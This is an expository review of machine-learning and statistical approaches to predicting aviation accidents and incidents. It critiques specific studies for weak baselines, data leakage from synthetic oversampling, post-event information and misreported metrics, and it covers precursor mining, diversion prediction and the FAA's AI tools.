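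The forecast is vague partly because the model treats each year's effect as independent of the one before. Actual rates persist from year to year. They were below 26 per million in every year to 2012 and have been above it in every year since. A model whose level changes over time, like the Spanish one, would use that persistence. Ignoring changes in the rate would be worse. A Poisson forecast that repeated the 2024 count of 1,678 would have missed by 201, although the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is only 56 from chance alone.

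Even an accurate forecast of incursions would reveal little about where a collision is likely. Fewer than 1% of the recorded incursions were in the two most serious categories, and Kolomiiets found a rank correlation of only −0.08 between how often incursions happen at an airport and how severe they are. Severity was much more closely related to the type of error. The odds of a more severe rating were nearly nine times as high for incursions caused by controllers as for those caused by pilots, which made up about 60% of the total. If a regulator sent inspectors to the airports with the highest forecast rates, most would go to small general-aviation fields, where incursions are frequent but seldom severe.

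## Machine learning on accident and incident reports

Classifiers learn from the details of individual events rather than from the totals that count models use. Researchers start with past reports in which each event has a label, such as whether it was an accident or an incident, how much damage it caused, or whether it was fatal. An algorithm searches for combinations of details that are associated with each label. Researchers then test the model on hold-out data, which are reports they did not use to fit it.

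The inputs are either coded fields, such as engine type and wind speed, or the written narrative. Most algorithms need numbers, so researchers usually give each category its own column. An aircraft with a piston engine has a 1 in the "piston" column and a 0 in the columns for other engine types.

### Four families of classifier

**Random forests** combine many decision trees. A tree sorts events by a series of yes-or-no questions, and at each step the algorithm picks the question that gives the purest groups. A common measure is

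Gini impurity = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of class i in the group. The impurity is 0 if all events belong to one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. Ramadhan, Faadhilah and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Prediction of Fatalities in Flight Accidents*, used 17,233 Aviation Safety Network records going back to 1951, of which 6,237 were fatal, so the impurity starts at 0.462. Asking whether the flight was a scheduled passenger service separates 6,126 events, 28% of them fatal, from 11,107 others, 41% of them fatal. The average impurity falls only to 0.455, so this question does little on its own.

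A single tree with many questions tends to fit its training data too closely. A random forest therefore grows hundreds of trees and uses their most common prediction. Each tree is built from a random sample of the events, and each question is chosen from a random subset of the fields.

**Gradient boosting** grows its trees one after another. It begins with the same score for every event, fits a small tree to the errors, adds part of that tree's output, and repeats:

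new score = old score + η × output of a tree fitted to the remaining errors,

where η is a small number such as 0.1. A final formula turns the score into a probability. XGBoost, a popular version, also penalises complicated trees. Boosting can continue until it fits random scatter. The XGBoost model that Thenmalar, Yadav and Kishore, in *Advanced Predictive Analytics for Aircraft Accident Severity Using Deep Learning*, trained on 7,000 records got all of them right, but only 95.9% of the 3,000 test records.

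**Support vector machines** (SVMs) treat each event as a point in a space with one dimension per input. They fit the boundary w·x + b = 0 that leaves the widest gap between two classes, with a penalty for points on the wrong side. Only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies. A kernel function allows a curved boundary by working as if the data had more dimensions. For accident data with many categories, *Prediction of Severity of Aviation Landing Accidents Using Support Vector Machine Models* (Silagyi, 2022) recommends a radial kernel, which measures how close events are to one another.

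**Neural networks** pass the inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer turns a score z for each class into a probability:

P(class k) = e^(z_k) ÷ Σ e^(z_j), summed over all classes j.

Training a neural network adjusts its weights in small steps to raise the probability it assigns to the correct labels. Some researchers have combined neural networks with support vector machines to classify reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

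### From text to numbers

The simplest text methods count words and ignore their order. TF-IDF, a common weighting, gives each word in a report the value

number of times it appears × ln(number of reports ÷ number of reports containing it).

In a collection of 10,000 reports, the second factor is 0.7 for a word found in half of them and 6.9 for a word found in only ten, so rare technical terms get more weight. All four families can use these values as inputs.

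Neural networks more often use embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. A recurrent network such as an LSTM can then process the words in order. In *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing*, Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025) prepared NTSB narratives for this kind of processing by removing punctuation and very common words, reducing the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and replacing each one with a number. They then cut or padded every report to 2,000 entries.

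Ordinary embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, adjust those numbers to the surrounding words, so "stall" is represented differently when it refers to a wing than when it refers to a compressor. Developers train a transformer on a large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune it on labelled reports. *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification* (2025) describes two transformers made for aviation, Aviation-BERT and SafeAeroBERT. Aviation-BERT is better at predicting missing words in aviation text, although that does not guarantee better classification.

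A more advanced model may classify reports only slightly better than a simpler one, or no better. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on classifying whether the aircraft itself was the main problem in about 89,000 ASRS reports, split evenly between yes and no. The pretrained transformer RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM had average F1 scores within 0.001 of each other, at about 0.875 on the reporters' own narratives. TF-IDF with a linear classifier did slightly better than the LSTM on the same text.

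Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, can analyse reports without a labelled training set. The user writes instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and can ask for a list of hazards or causes instead of a single class.

### Accuracy compared with always guessing the largest class

Most of the studies report accuracy, so the first baseline is a rule that puts every event in the largest class. Few of the models are much more accurate than this rule.

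| Task | Largest class | Accuracy of always guessing it | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US events: accident or incident | accident | 91.9% | 93% |
| US events: four levels of damage | substantial | 89.6% | 87.9–90.0% |
| Australian events: accident, serious incident or incident | incident | about 74% | 73.9–75.0% |
| World events: fatal or non-fatal | non-fatal | 63.8% | 78.8–79.6% |

*Data-Driven Decision-Making in Aviation Safety Management Systems* (Sharma, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) classified 17,275 NTSB events from January 2015 to July 2025 as accidents or incidents, using 14 fields about the aircraft, crew, flight and weather. Only 1,405 of the events were incidents, because the NTSB investigates few of them. A random forest, an SVM and XGBoost each reached 93% accuracy but found only 26–29% of the incidents. The NTSB chooses which incidents to investigate, so the models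 may have partly learned how it chooses.

In the study in the second row, Nanyonga and colleagues tested whether the text of NTSB narratives indicates how badly the aircraft was damaged. The dataset had 16,919 reports from 2005 to 2020. The damage was substantial in 15,163 of them, as expected, because major damage is one of the criteria for classifying an event as an accident. Another 1,409 aircraft were destroyed, 195 had minor damage and 152 had none.

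A rule that calls every aircraft substantially damaged would be 89.6% accurate, which is a more relevant baseline than the one the study uses, the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. The best network's accuracy was 90.0%. It classified about 13 more reports correctly than the rule would in a test set of some 3,400, a difference that could be due to chance. One network, with three kinds of recurrent layer, had a precision of 80%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 85%. The rule would have the same scores if the averages are weighted by class size, as they appear to be.

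The networks with the highest accuracy may not have learned the most. The plain LSTM's accuracy was only 88.9%, but its F1 was 88%, so it probably classified some of the destroyed aircraft correctly. Separate scores for each damage level would have shown whether it did.

The Australian figures come from Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia*. Their data cover 20,894 incidents, 3,402 accidents and 1,966 serious incidents from 2003 to 2023. The inputs include location, type of activity, registration type and fuel. A neural network classed practically every test event as an incident and was 73.9% accurate, so incidents made up roughly that share of the test set. Their share of the full data is higher, at 79.6%, perhaps because the study dropped records with missing values. An SVM, a random forest and logistic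 regression (a simpler linear method) found 3–9% of the accidents. No model found any serious incidents.

Ramadhan and colleagues beat the guessing rule by about 16 percentage points. Their inputs describe the aircraft, the type of service and the phase of flight, which are clearly related to whether people survive. For example, about 70% of the recorded events during approach were fatal, compared with 28% of those on scheduled passenger flights. In a project report from the Erdős Institute, however, models using the coded NTSB fields predicted severity only marginally better than simple guesses.

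### SMOTE and other synthetic records

A common response to class imbalance is to create artificial examples of the rare class. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, takes a record x from that class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

new record = x + u × (neighbour − x), with u random between 0 and 1.

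It repeats this until the classes have the intended sizes. Sharma and colleagues correctly set their test data aside before applying SMOTE, and applied it only to the training data.

| Model | Incident precision, before → after SMOTE | Incident recall | Accident recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
| SVM | 0.69 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
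| XGBoost | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.90 |

SMOTE made all three models more likely to classify an event as an incident. The published counts imply a test set with about 281 incidents and 3,170 accidents. After SMOTE, the random forest correctly identified about 160 more incidents, but it also misclassified about 310 accidents as incidents, up from about 36. Sharma and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed event can be worse than a false alarm. In this dataset, however, the models miss fewer incidents, which are the milder events, and misclassify more accidents.

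Lowering the original model's threshold might have had a similar effect. The study reports ROC areas of 0.92 to 0.94 with SMOTE but none without it, so it does not show whether SMOTE improved the ranking of events.

SMOTE also distorts predicted probabilities, because the model trains on data in which the classes are equally common. If the synthetic records resemble real ones, a predicted 50% chance of "incident" corresponds to only about 8% in the original data. Calibrated probabilities therefore require a correction.

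Applying SMOTE before the split causes two further problems. The first is leakage, since a synthetic record in the test set may have been built from a record in the training set. The model is then tested on a case very similar to one it was trained on. SMOTE builds each synthetic record from two existing ones, and with a random 80/20 split, about 96% of the synthetic test records have at least one of those two in the training data.

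The second problem is that the test set no longer has the real class proportions. After SMOTE, the random forest of Sharma and colleagues had a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.57 on incidents. On a test set with equal classes, the same model, with the same recall and the same error rate on accidents, would have had a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.87.

#### The 99.9% result from Australia

Something similar very probably happened in the Australian study. Nanyonga and colleagues created synthetic records of 16,000 accidents and 17,000 serious incidents using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records and can then generate new ones. Accuracy rose to 95.0% for logistic regression, 98.7% for the SVM, 99.2% for the neural network and 99.9% for the random forest.

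The article says it used synthetic data only for training and real records for evaluation. But it also describes splitting the balanced data set 4:1 into training and test sets, which would put synthetic records in both. The preprint, *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia* (2025), does not say that the synthetic data were used only for training. It describes adding them during data preparation, before the split, and reports the same scores as the article for each class.

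The scores themselves point the same way. Logistic regression found 94% of accidents, 91% of serious incidents and practically all incidents, and nearly all its errors were confusions between the first two classes. These figures determine what its other scores should be for a given mix of classes:

| Logistic regression | Reported | Expected with the real class shares | Expected with synthetic records in the test set |
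|---|---|---|---|
| Accident precision | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Serious-incident precision | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 98.5% | 95.2% |

The SVM's precision for the two rarer classes is also consistent with a test set that contains synthetic records, but its accuracy of 98.7% is not and better fits the real class proportions. At least one of the published figures is therefore probably wrong.

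The comparison with Sharma and colleagues also suggests a problem with the Australian results. Synthetic records contain no new information about why events turn out differently, so using them only in training normally raises a model's recall and lowers its precision, as happened with the US data. In the Australian study both rose steeply, with the SVM's recall for accidents going from 0.04 to 0.95 and its precision from 0.67 to 0.91.

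If the test set included synthetic records, they made up about four-fifths of its accidents and nine-tenths of its serious incidents, so a model could score well largely by recognising the generator's output. This would not fully explain the random forest's perfect scores, because the forest would also have had to classify nearly all the real events correctly. The scores are also identical in the two versions of the paper, although the preprint allows each tree 30 successive splits and the article only two. The 75% accuracy on the original data is more credible.

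#### Two less clear cases

Ramadhan and colleagues applied SMOTE "before model training" but do not explain when they split the data. Their scores show no sign that SMOTE balanced the test set. Accuracy is the average of the recall for the two classes, weighted by class size. For all three models, the reported accuracy matches a weight of about 64% on "sensitivity", which is the real share of non-fatal events.

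The study defines sensitivity as the share of fatal accidents found, but the weights in the same calculation also show that its sensitivity figures are actually for non-fatal accidents. Ramadhan and colleagues recommend the random forest to authorities that want to miss as few fatal accidents as possible. With the labels corrected, it finds 78% of fatal accidents, the lowest share of the three models. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each field as independent evidence, finds the most, at 83%.

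Thenmalar and colleagues mention synthetic sampling but don't say whether they applied it before or after splitting the data, or how common each class was. Their accuracy of up to 97.9% is therefore impossible to interpret. They name the FAA, the NTSB and two accident archives as sources but don't say which supplied fields such as "Safety Score" and "Adverse Weather Metric".

### Information from after the event

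A model can also score well because its inputs reveal the answer. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), a study of road accidents, calls this outcome leakage, meaning that a model trains on signals that are unavailable when someone has to make the decision. It adds that crash-severity models rarely control for this leakage.

Accident narratives can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. An investigator who writes that fire consumed the wreckage, for example, has already given the damage level. The NTSB narratives in the damage study were the analysis sections of completed investigations, written by people who knew the outcome, although Nanyonga and colleagues describe the text as an account of events before the accident. A maintenance team would already have seen the aircraft by the time such an analysis existed, so the predicted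 damage would come too late to help the team plan repairs, which is the use Nanyonga and colleagues suggest.

Ihshaish and colleagues used records of 5,792 repairs of one type of cockpit display to measure how much it can matter when a text is written. Each repair had three descriptions, and the models had to identify which parts the workshop replaced.

| Text | Written | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
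| Customer's report | before any workshop examination | 0.33 |
| Technician's report | after diagnosis | 0.78 |
| Repair record | during or after the repair | 0.91 |

When Ihshaish and colleagues changed the model on these data, the score changed by at most 0.09. Some of the gain from later texts is legitimate, because the technician knew more than the customer. But a workshop that ordered parts based on customers' reports would get only the performance in the first row.

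Masking words that reveal the outcome only partly prevents leakage. When Ihshaish and colleagues masked the outcome terms in the repair records, the score fell by no more than 0.04. The road-accident study also masks such terms, but it describes the remaining text as "leakage-controlled" and allows that some clues may remain. For example, a long, detailed report may itself indicate a serious accident.

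Coded fields can also leak information about the outcome. Damage and injury are part of the definition of an accident, so a model given both could largely reconstruct the label from the definition. Sharma and colleagues left out damage, although the NTSB database includes it, but they included an occurrence code, which describes the type of event and can't be known before the event happens.

Missing values are a subtler problem. Sharma and colleagues coded many of them as "unknown", including 40% of the entries on whether a flight plan was active. If investigators fill in fewer fields for incidents than for accidents, a model can tell the two apart by the "unknown" entries, which reflect paperwork rather than safety. The Erdős Institute project found that missing values in NTSB data were not random.

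Thenmalar and colleagues may have introduced a more direct form of leakage. They trained one network on low-severity accidents and another on high-severity ones, then combined them. They don't explain how the system would choose between the networks for a new accident, whose severity it is supposed to predict.

By contrast, most inputs in the Australian study, such as the fuel and the type of activity, are known before take-off, and the researchers removed the written summaries. On the original data, the study's models also identified almost no cases outside the largest class.

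### One model for several countries

Omrani Sharif Abad, Etemadfard and Shad (2024), in *Assessment of aviation accident datasets in severity prediction through machine learning*, tested whether a single model could predict accident severity in the United States, Canada and Australia. They first trained neural networks, decision trees and SVMs separately for each country, using accident records from January 2008 to January 2023. They then kept only the fields that all three countries record, regrouped the categories to match, and trained a common model.

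The separate models were more accurate, and the best result was 81%, with an SVM. It is unclear how good that is without the share of accidents in the largest severity class, since 81% would be impressive if that share were 50% but poor if it were 85%.

The comparison between separate and common models is more informative, but its result has two possible explanations. The common model could not use fields that only one or two countries record, which could lower its accuracy even if accidents followed the same patterns everywhere. Alternatively, the same field may relate to severity differently in each country, because the types of flying differ or because countries have different rules for which events to record. Training separate models on only the shared fields would help distinguish these explanations.

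Data from other countries could therefore still be useful despite this result. A country with few accidents might benefit from using its own records to adjust a model fitted to all three countries, similar to the shrinkage used for airport rates. However, neither kind of model could predict severity before an accident if its inputs include causes that investigators established afterwards.

### Severity given an accident

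Even without leakage, a model trained on accident files can estimate how likely an accident is to be fatal, but not how likely a flight is to have an accident. Suppose one kind of operation has 10 accidents per million flights, of which 10% are fatal, and another has one accident per million flights, of which 50% are fatal. A severity model would correctly rate accidents in the second operation as five times as likely to be fatal, even though the first has twice as many fatal accidents per flight.

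Ramadhan and colleagues treat the fatal share, which is the number of fatal accidents in a phase of flight divided by all recorded events in that phase, as a measure of the risk of flying. They describe it as adjusted for exposure, but dividing by events does not account for the number of flights or the time spent in that phase. Manoeuvring has the highest fatal share, at about 74%, but an hour of manoeuvring is not necessarily more likely to end in a fatal accident than an hour of any other phase.

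They also suggest connecting their model to airlines' flight-monitoring systems. The model could not produce a useful warning there, because its training data contain no uneventful flights. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their classifiers could support proactive hazard identification, but the same objection applies, at least if that means predicting which flights will have an accident.

### Sorting and coding reports

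Supporters of these models can reply that much of their value is in processing reports rather than forecasting. ASRS alone receives more reports than any analyst could read closely. For this purpose, a model can legitimately use a narrative written after the event, because the report already exists when the model is applied. Sharma and colleagues themselves propose using models to sort past safety reports into hazard categories for analysts.

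After SMOTE, the random forest put about 550 of some 3,450 test events in the incident class, so an analyst looking for incidents would find 84% of them by reading 16% of the events. The NTSB already labels its events, so nobody needs this list, but the same approach could help with a large file of unlabelled reports. Such a search would still miss minor events that were never reported.

Classifiers can also help find mistakes in the labels. In an earlier version of the display data, GE Aerospace engineers reviewed 168 cases in which a model's prediction from the technician's report differed from the recorded parts. They attributed 126 to inconsistencies between the report and the parts record, and 35 to the model. The engineers could see the model's prediction during the review, which may have influenced them. They did not check cases where the prediction matched the record.

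Ihshaish and colleagues compared predictions from the reporter's narrative in ASRS reports with predictions from the analyst's short summary. The two disagreed in 11.3% of test cases. Reviewing these cases caught more errors than reviewing the same number of cases in which the model was least confident. The method works only after an analyst has written the summary, so it can help check codes but not choose which new reports to read first.

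Generative models could extract more detail from a report than a single label. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small language model could extract hazards, human factors, consequences and other concepts, and the links between them, from 300 NTSB narratives. The reference answers contained 3,763 concepts and 467 links. The best F1 was 32% for concepts and 7% for links. On 35 of the narratives, the larger Qwen3-8B reached 51% for concepts and 35% for links. Both models are small by current standards, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest language models can do.

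The same paper cites a much higher result by Xiang and colleagues, who used language models to extract causes from NTSB reports. In a check of 50 reports, 95–96% of the extracted causes were correct. This figure measures precision, so it does not account for causes the models missed. An agency counting how often a hazard occurs also needs to know the recall and be able to check the answers against the source. When Nanyonga and colleagues gave SmolLM2 worked examples similar to each narrative, only 59% of the passages it quoted as evidence appeared word for word in the report.

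## Predicting risk from flight and weather data

To warn about a particular flight, a model must learn how ordinary flights differ from those that go wrong, using only information available before the outcome. Accident files rarely make this possible, so researchers use data collected on every flight.

Flight recorders provide the most detailed flight data. Airlines collect the recordings in programmes called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), which can cover more than 300 variables, including speed, engine power, flap position and the pilots' switch settings. Radar tracks and ADS-B, the position and speed signals that aircraft broadcast, cover many operators but do not show how the crew set the flaps. Weather data come from airport reports, automatic stations and forecasts.

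Accidents are too rare to train on, so most models instead predict a more common event that analysts believe is related to accidents.

| Stand-in event | Typical label | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard landing | vertical acceleration at touchdown above a limit | most cause no damage |
| Unstable approach | speed, descent rate or flap setting outside limits below a set height | most end in an ordinary landing |
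| Go-around | the crew abandons the landing and climbs away | often the safe response to a problem |
| Runway overrun | the aircraft passes the end of the runway | rare, so models may need a further stand-in, such as a late touchdown |

### From flight data to an alarm

Once researchers have chosen a stand-in event, building the model takes five steps:

1. Write a rule that labels each flight, such as "airspeed at 1,000 feet exceeded the target by more than the tolerance".
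2. Cut each flight into short time windows and summarise the data in each one, for example by the average speed and the change in height.
3. Train a classifier on windows that end before the event. A window counts as positive if the event follows within a chosen horizon, say two minutes.
4. Choose the probability that triggers an alarm, using flights that played no part in training.
5. On a further set of flights, measure the share of events caught, the number of false alarms and the warning time, which is the time between the alarm and the event.

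The data must exclude windows that overlap the event, or the model will detect the event instead of predicting it. All windows from one flight should also be in the same set, either training or test, because neighbouring windows are nearly identical.

The chance of a false alarm grows over a flight as more windows are checked. If each of 100 windows had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 10% of ordinary flights would raise at least one. Designers can require several suspicious windows in a row before an alarm is raised, which reduces false alarms but leaves less warning time.

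*Generative augmentation of imbalanced flight records for flight diversion prediction* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026) reviews an earlier model by Di Ciccio and colleagues that used such a rule to predict diversions, where a flight lands somewhere other than its planned destination. The model learned what normal flights look like from their progress, speed and altitude, and raised an alarm after enough consecutive abnormal intervals. On 1,130 flights, 68 of them diverted, it had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.74, so it caught about 50 diversions and raised about five false alarms.

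The average warning came 62 minutes before the aircraft landed. This helps the freight companies for which the researchers built the model, since they need time to redirect trucks. But some warnings may have come after the aircraft had already turned away, because the 62 minutes are counted back from the landing rather than from the crew's decision to divert.

The precision also depends on how common diversions are in the sample. In the first model's sample, 6% of flights diverted, but in a later study by Dalmau and Gawinowski, only 0.2% of 13.6 million flights in Europe's flight-planning zone did. At that rate, the first model's precision would fall from 91% to about 24% if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

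Dalmau and Gawinowski used gradient-boosted trees to predict diversions from flight plans, airport weather reports and traffic restrictions. Their model had a precision of 0.82 but a recall of only 0.32. Some misses were unavoidable, because medical emergencies can't be predicted from weather data. The model also relied on weather observed close to the arrival time. Four hours before arrival, its average precision was 0.08, which is about 40 times the value for guessing, but most alarms were still false. In a live trial, recall ranged from 0.70 for diversions in extremely poor visibility to zero for those related to storms.

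### Precursor mining

An airline often knows that a flight had a problem but not when the problem began. Precursor mining uses a label for the whole flight to find the moments linked to the problem. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017) combines this idea with a recurrent neural network.

The stand-in event was flying too fast on approach. Airlines usually check speed against a target at 1,000 feet. Janakiraman required the excess to last from one nautical mile before that point to one mile after it, so that a gust or a noisy reading would not count. The data came from Airbus A319s and A320s that an unnamed airline flew in Europe in 2010 and 2011, and about 500 flights met the definition. Each record covered roughly the last 25 miles before touchdown, with some 60 variables at each of about 100 quarter-mile steps. Janakiraman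 removed airspeed and several close substitutes because they would have revealed the outcome.

At each step t, the network uses the data up to that point to calculate a probability p(t) that the flight belongs to the "too fast" group. The probability for the whole flight is the highest of these:

ŷ = max(p(1), p(2), …, p(L)),

where L is the number of steps. Training reduces the loss

−[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)],

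where y is 1 for a flight with the event and 0 for an ordinary flight. For an ordinary flight, the loss is small only if the probability stays low at every step. For a flight with the event, one high step is enough. The network therefore learns to give high probabilities to moments that rarely occur on ordinary flights, although nobody has labelled those moments.

Janakiraman compared the network with simplified versions of itself and with older methods, using the area under the ROC curve for whole flights:

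| Model | ROC area on test flights |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.984 |
| Without the large layer after the recurrent one | 0.979 |
| Without the recurrent layer | 0.945 |
| Support vector machine with past steps added | 0.880 |
| ADOPT, an earlier precursor method | 0.828 |
| Support vector machine | 0.798 |

The recurrent layer clearly helped, but the large layer may have added nothing. The test set had about 100 flights with the event, so an area under the curve near 0.98 has a standard error of roughly 0.01, twice the gap between the first two rows. Janakiraman suggests that the event was simple enough for the smaller network. ADOPT's score is a weak comparison because ADOPT was not designed to classify whole flights.

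A much simpler rule, an alarm for late flaps, would also have done well. One mile before the 1,000-foot check, the crew had set the final flaps on about 85% of ordinary flights but on only 12% of those that were too fast. The alarm would therefore catch 88% of the events and flag 15% of ordinary flights. Its ROC area is about 0.87, higher than for two of the methods in the table. Janakiraman found the rule by examining what the network had flagged, which supports using precursor mining to explore data.

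The ROC areas are weaker evidence of forecasting ability because the records ran to touchdown, so the highest probability could come from a moment during or after the excess speed. The loss does not reward an early alarm over a late one. The network could also have estimated the speed indirectly if its inputs still included angle of attack and weight, which together with the flap setting largely determine speed in steady flight.

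The paper does not report an average warning time, but two of its examples show how long a warning might be. On one flight, the late flaps stood out about five miles from the runway, two miles before the check, which is a warning of 48 seconds at 150 knots. On another, the crew had set the reference speed too high about ten miles out, which would have allowed a warning of two to three minutes. An alarm that early could still be wrong. Janakiraman describes an ordinary flight with the same early sign, on which the speed came down in time, and another on which the flaps were late but the speed stayed normal.

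When an event is uncommon, even a strong precursor is usually not followed by it. If 1% of approaches were too fast at the check, only about 6% of flights with late flaps would be too fast. It is also unclear whether late flaps cause the excess speed. Janakiraman notes that on one flight the crew may have delayed the flaps because the aircraft was already too fast.

### Synthetic records of rare diversions

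Janakiraman had about 500 examples of the event, but many stand-ins for accidents are rarer. Aly and colleagues tested whether artificial examples can make up for the shortage. They used one month of US domestic flights involving New York airports, with 127 diversions among about 61,000 flights. A random forest trained on the real data had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.066, compared with 0.002 for guessing.

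The researchers then trained generators on the diverted flights and added about 1,000 artificial diversions to the training data. One generator was a variational autoencoder, the type of network used in the Australian study. Two others, CTGAN and CopulaGAN, each train one network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. Unlike SMOTE, these methods learn a distribution for whole records. After tuning, the areas under the precision-recall curve on real test flights were 0.44 for the autoencoder, 0.34 for CopulaGAN and 0.28 for CTGAN.

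Part of this four- to sevenfold gain may come from leakage. The generators were trained on all 127 diversions, including those in the test set. An artificial record could therefore repeat a test flight's tail number or destination, both of which the forest used as inputs. Aly and colleagues checked for copies and found none, but they compared only numerical fields, so they would have missed a repeated tail number.

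Tuning may also have inflated the scores. For each generator, the researchers tried up to 100 settings and chose between them partly by the precision-recall area on real held-out flights. They report the scores of the chosen settings as results, so the results appear to come from the same flights used to choose the settings. This probably explains only some of the gain, because settings that would have been chosen mainly for producing realistic records, not for prediction, still scored between 0.16 and 0.30.

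Leakage does not guarantee a high score. The Gaussian copula, a simpler statistical generator, also learned from all the diversions, yet the forest generally did worse with the copula's synthetic records than with real data alone. To rule out leakage, researchers would need to split the flights first, train the generators only on diversions in the training set, and test the final model once on a later month.

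The timing of the forecast also limits its use. Aly and colleagues suggest that dispatchers could use it to plan fuel, but the inputs include taxi time and take-off time, which are known only after the fuel is on board. The data also contain no weather, the main input in Dalmau and Gawinowski's work. Better information about each flight might help more than artificial copies of flights already in the dataset.

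### Brazilian occurrences and weather stations

Caetano (2023), in *Aviation accident and incident forecasting combining occurrence investigation and meteorological data*, added weather data to official records of 6,188 occurrences in Brazil from 2010 to 2021. The forecasting model used only the 786 complete records from Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Guarulhos. Each had 14 inputs about the flight and aircraft and eight weather inputs, such as hourly wind, temperature and pressure, from the nearer of two weather stations.

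The model predicts whether an occurrence was an accident, a serious incident or an incident. Its data include no ordinary flights, although Brazil had about 18.2 million aircraft movements in the period. The model therefore classifies severity and cannot show whether wind or rain makes an accident more likely. Caetano nevertheless proposes that pilots and airlines combine it with weather forecasts to estimate the probability of an accident, and suggests that later work add flights that ended safely.

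Incidents made up 83.4% of the cases in the three cities, so always guessing "incident" would be about 83% accurate. The six methods scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.20% |
| Extra trees | 90.14% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 86.07% |
| Gradient boosting | 85.91% |
| Decision tree | 85.21% |
| Naive Bayes | 70.25% |

The random forest's score corresponds to 152 correct answers out of 158, a fifth of the 786 cases. Guessing would get about 132 right, so the difference is too large to be chance in a single fair test. But the published code draws a new random split every five seconds, each giving a different score, and Caetano does not explain how the reported score was chosen. The scores for extra trees, gradient boosting and the single decision tree fit a test set of 142 cases, not 158, so the six methods were probably not all tested on the same cases.

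The inputs cast further doubt on the 96% accuracy. The date and the aircraft's registration were among the forest's three most important inputs. With a random split, the model can use them to match test records to training records from the same day or aircraft. A forecast for next year would involve new dates and many new aircraft. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones would show how accurate the model is under those conditions.

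The study does not report accuracy without the weather inputs, so how much they improve it is unknown. Wind direction, gusts and wind speed ranked fifth to seventh in importance, while rain ranked last of 22 inputs. Caetano treats rain's low rank as contradicting earlier research, but a random forest's importance scores tend to favour inputs with many different values, and hourly rainfall is usually zero. The weather stations are also away from the airports, and one served both São Paulo and Guarulhos.

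### Whether stand-in events predict accidents

A model can perfectly predict the event it uses as a stand-in for accidents and still be of little use for preventing them. According to Janakiraman, an airline with about 1,000 flights a day flagged some 900 safety incidents daily, not counting the mildest. At the 2025 world accident rate, that would be roughly 400,000 flagged incidents for every accident, so almost none of the incidents would lead to an accident, even if every accident followed one.

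Go-arounds can be a misleading proxy for accident risk. Abandoning an unstable approach is usually safer than continuing to land, but a model trained to predict go-arounds counts the abandoned approach as a bad outcome and the landing as ordinary. An airline that used the model's predictions to reduce go-arounds could end up with more accidents.

The case for a link rests partly on how accidents happen. Janakiraman cites industry statistics that about half of fatal accidents occur during final approach and landing, and names poor control of speed and height as a key cause of landing accidents. Speed matters because an aircraft that touches down 10% too fast has 21% more energy for the brakes to absorb. But excess speed at 1,000 feet is a weaker sign of risk than excess speed at touchdown, because the crew still has about a minute to correct it.

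In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Air Force Times' *FAA must do better after fatal DC Black Hawk crash* (2025) reports that members of Congress and the head of the NTSB asked why the FAA had not noticed an alarming number of earlier close calls there. The case makes a connection between close calls and collisions plausible, but analysts found it in hindsight. To measure how well close calls predict collisions, they would also have to count the airports that had many close calls and no collision.

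Kolomiiets found that the frequency of runway incursions at a US airport is almost unrelated to their severity, so the airports with the most incursions are not necessarily the most dangerous.

Measuring the link directly takes a great deal of data. Suppose that 3% of landings follow an unstable approach and that these landings are ten times as likely to end in an accident. The share of accidents that follow an unstable approach would be

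0.03 × 10 ÷ (0.03 × 10 + 0.97) = 24%.

The other 76% of landing accidents would happen on flights without the warning sign, however good the model. If a file contained 10 landing accidents, two or more after unstable approaches would be reasonable evidence of a link, since this would happen only about 3% of the time if there were no link. It would happen about 72% of the time if unstable approaches raised the risk tenfold, but only 11% of the time if they doubled it. At one landing accident per million flights, the file would need recordings from about 10 million flights to include 10 accidents.

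A single airline cannot collect that many in a reasonable time, so the evidence would have to come from data pooled across airlines. In the US, a ten-year study requested by Congress is examining whether the industry should collect more data on accident precursors. The study has produced the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*.

### The FAA's AI tools in 2026

The FAA introduced or expanded two AI systems in 2026, and neither forecasts the probability that a flight will have an accident. The larger one, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows and find potential conflicts before flights depart, according to the FAA's fact sheet of the same name.

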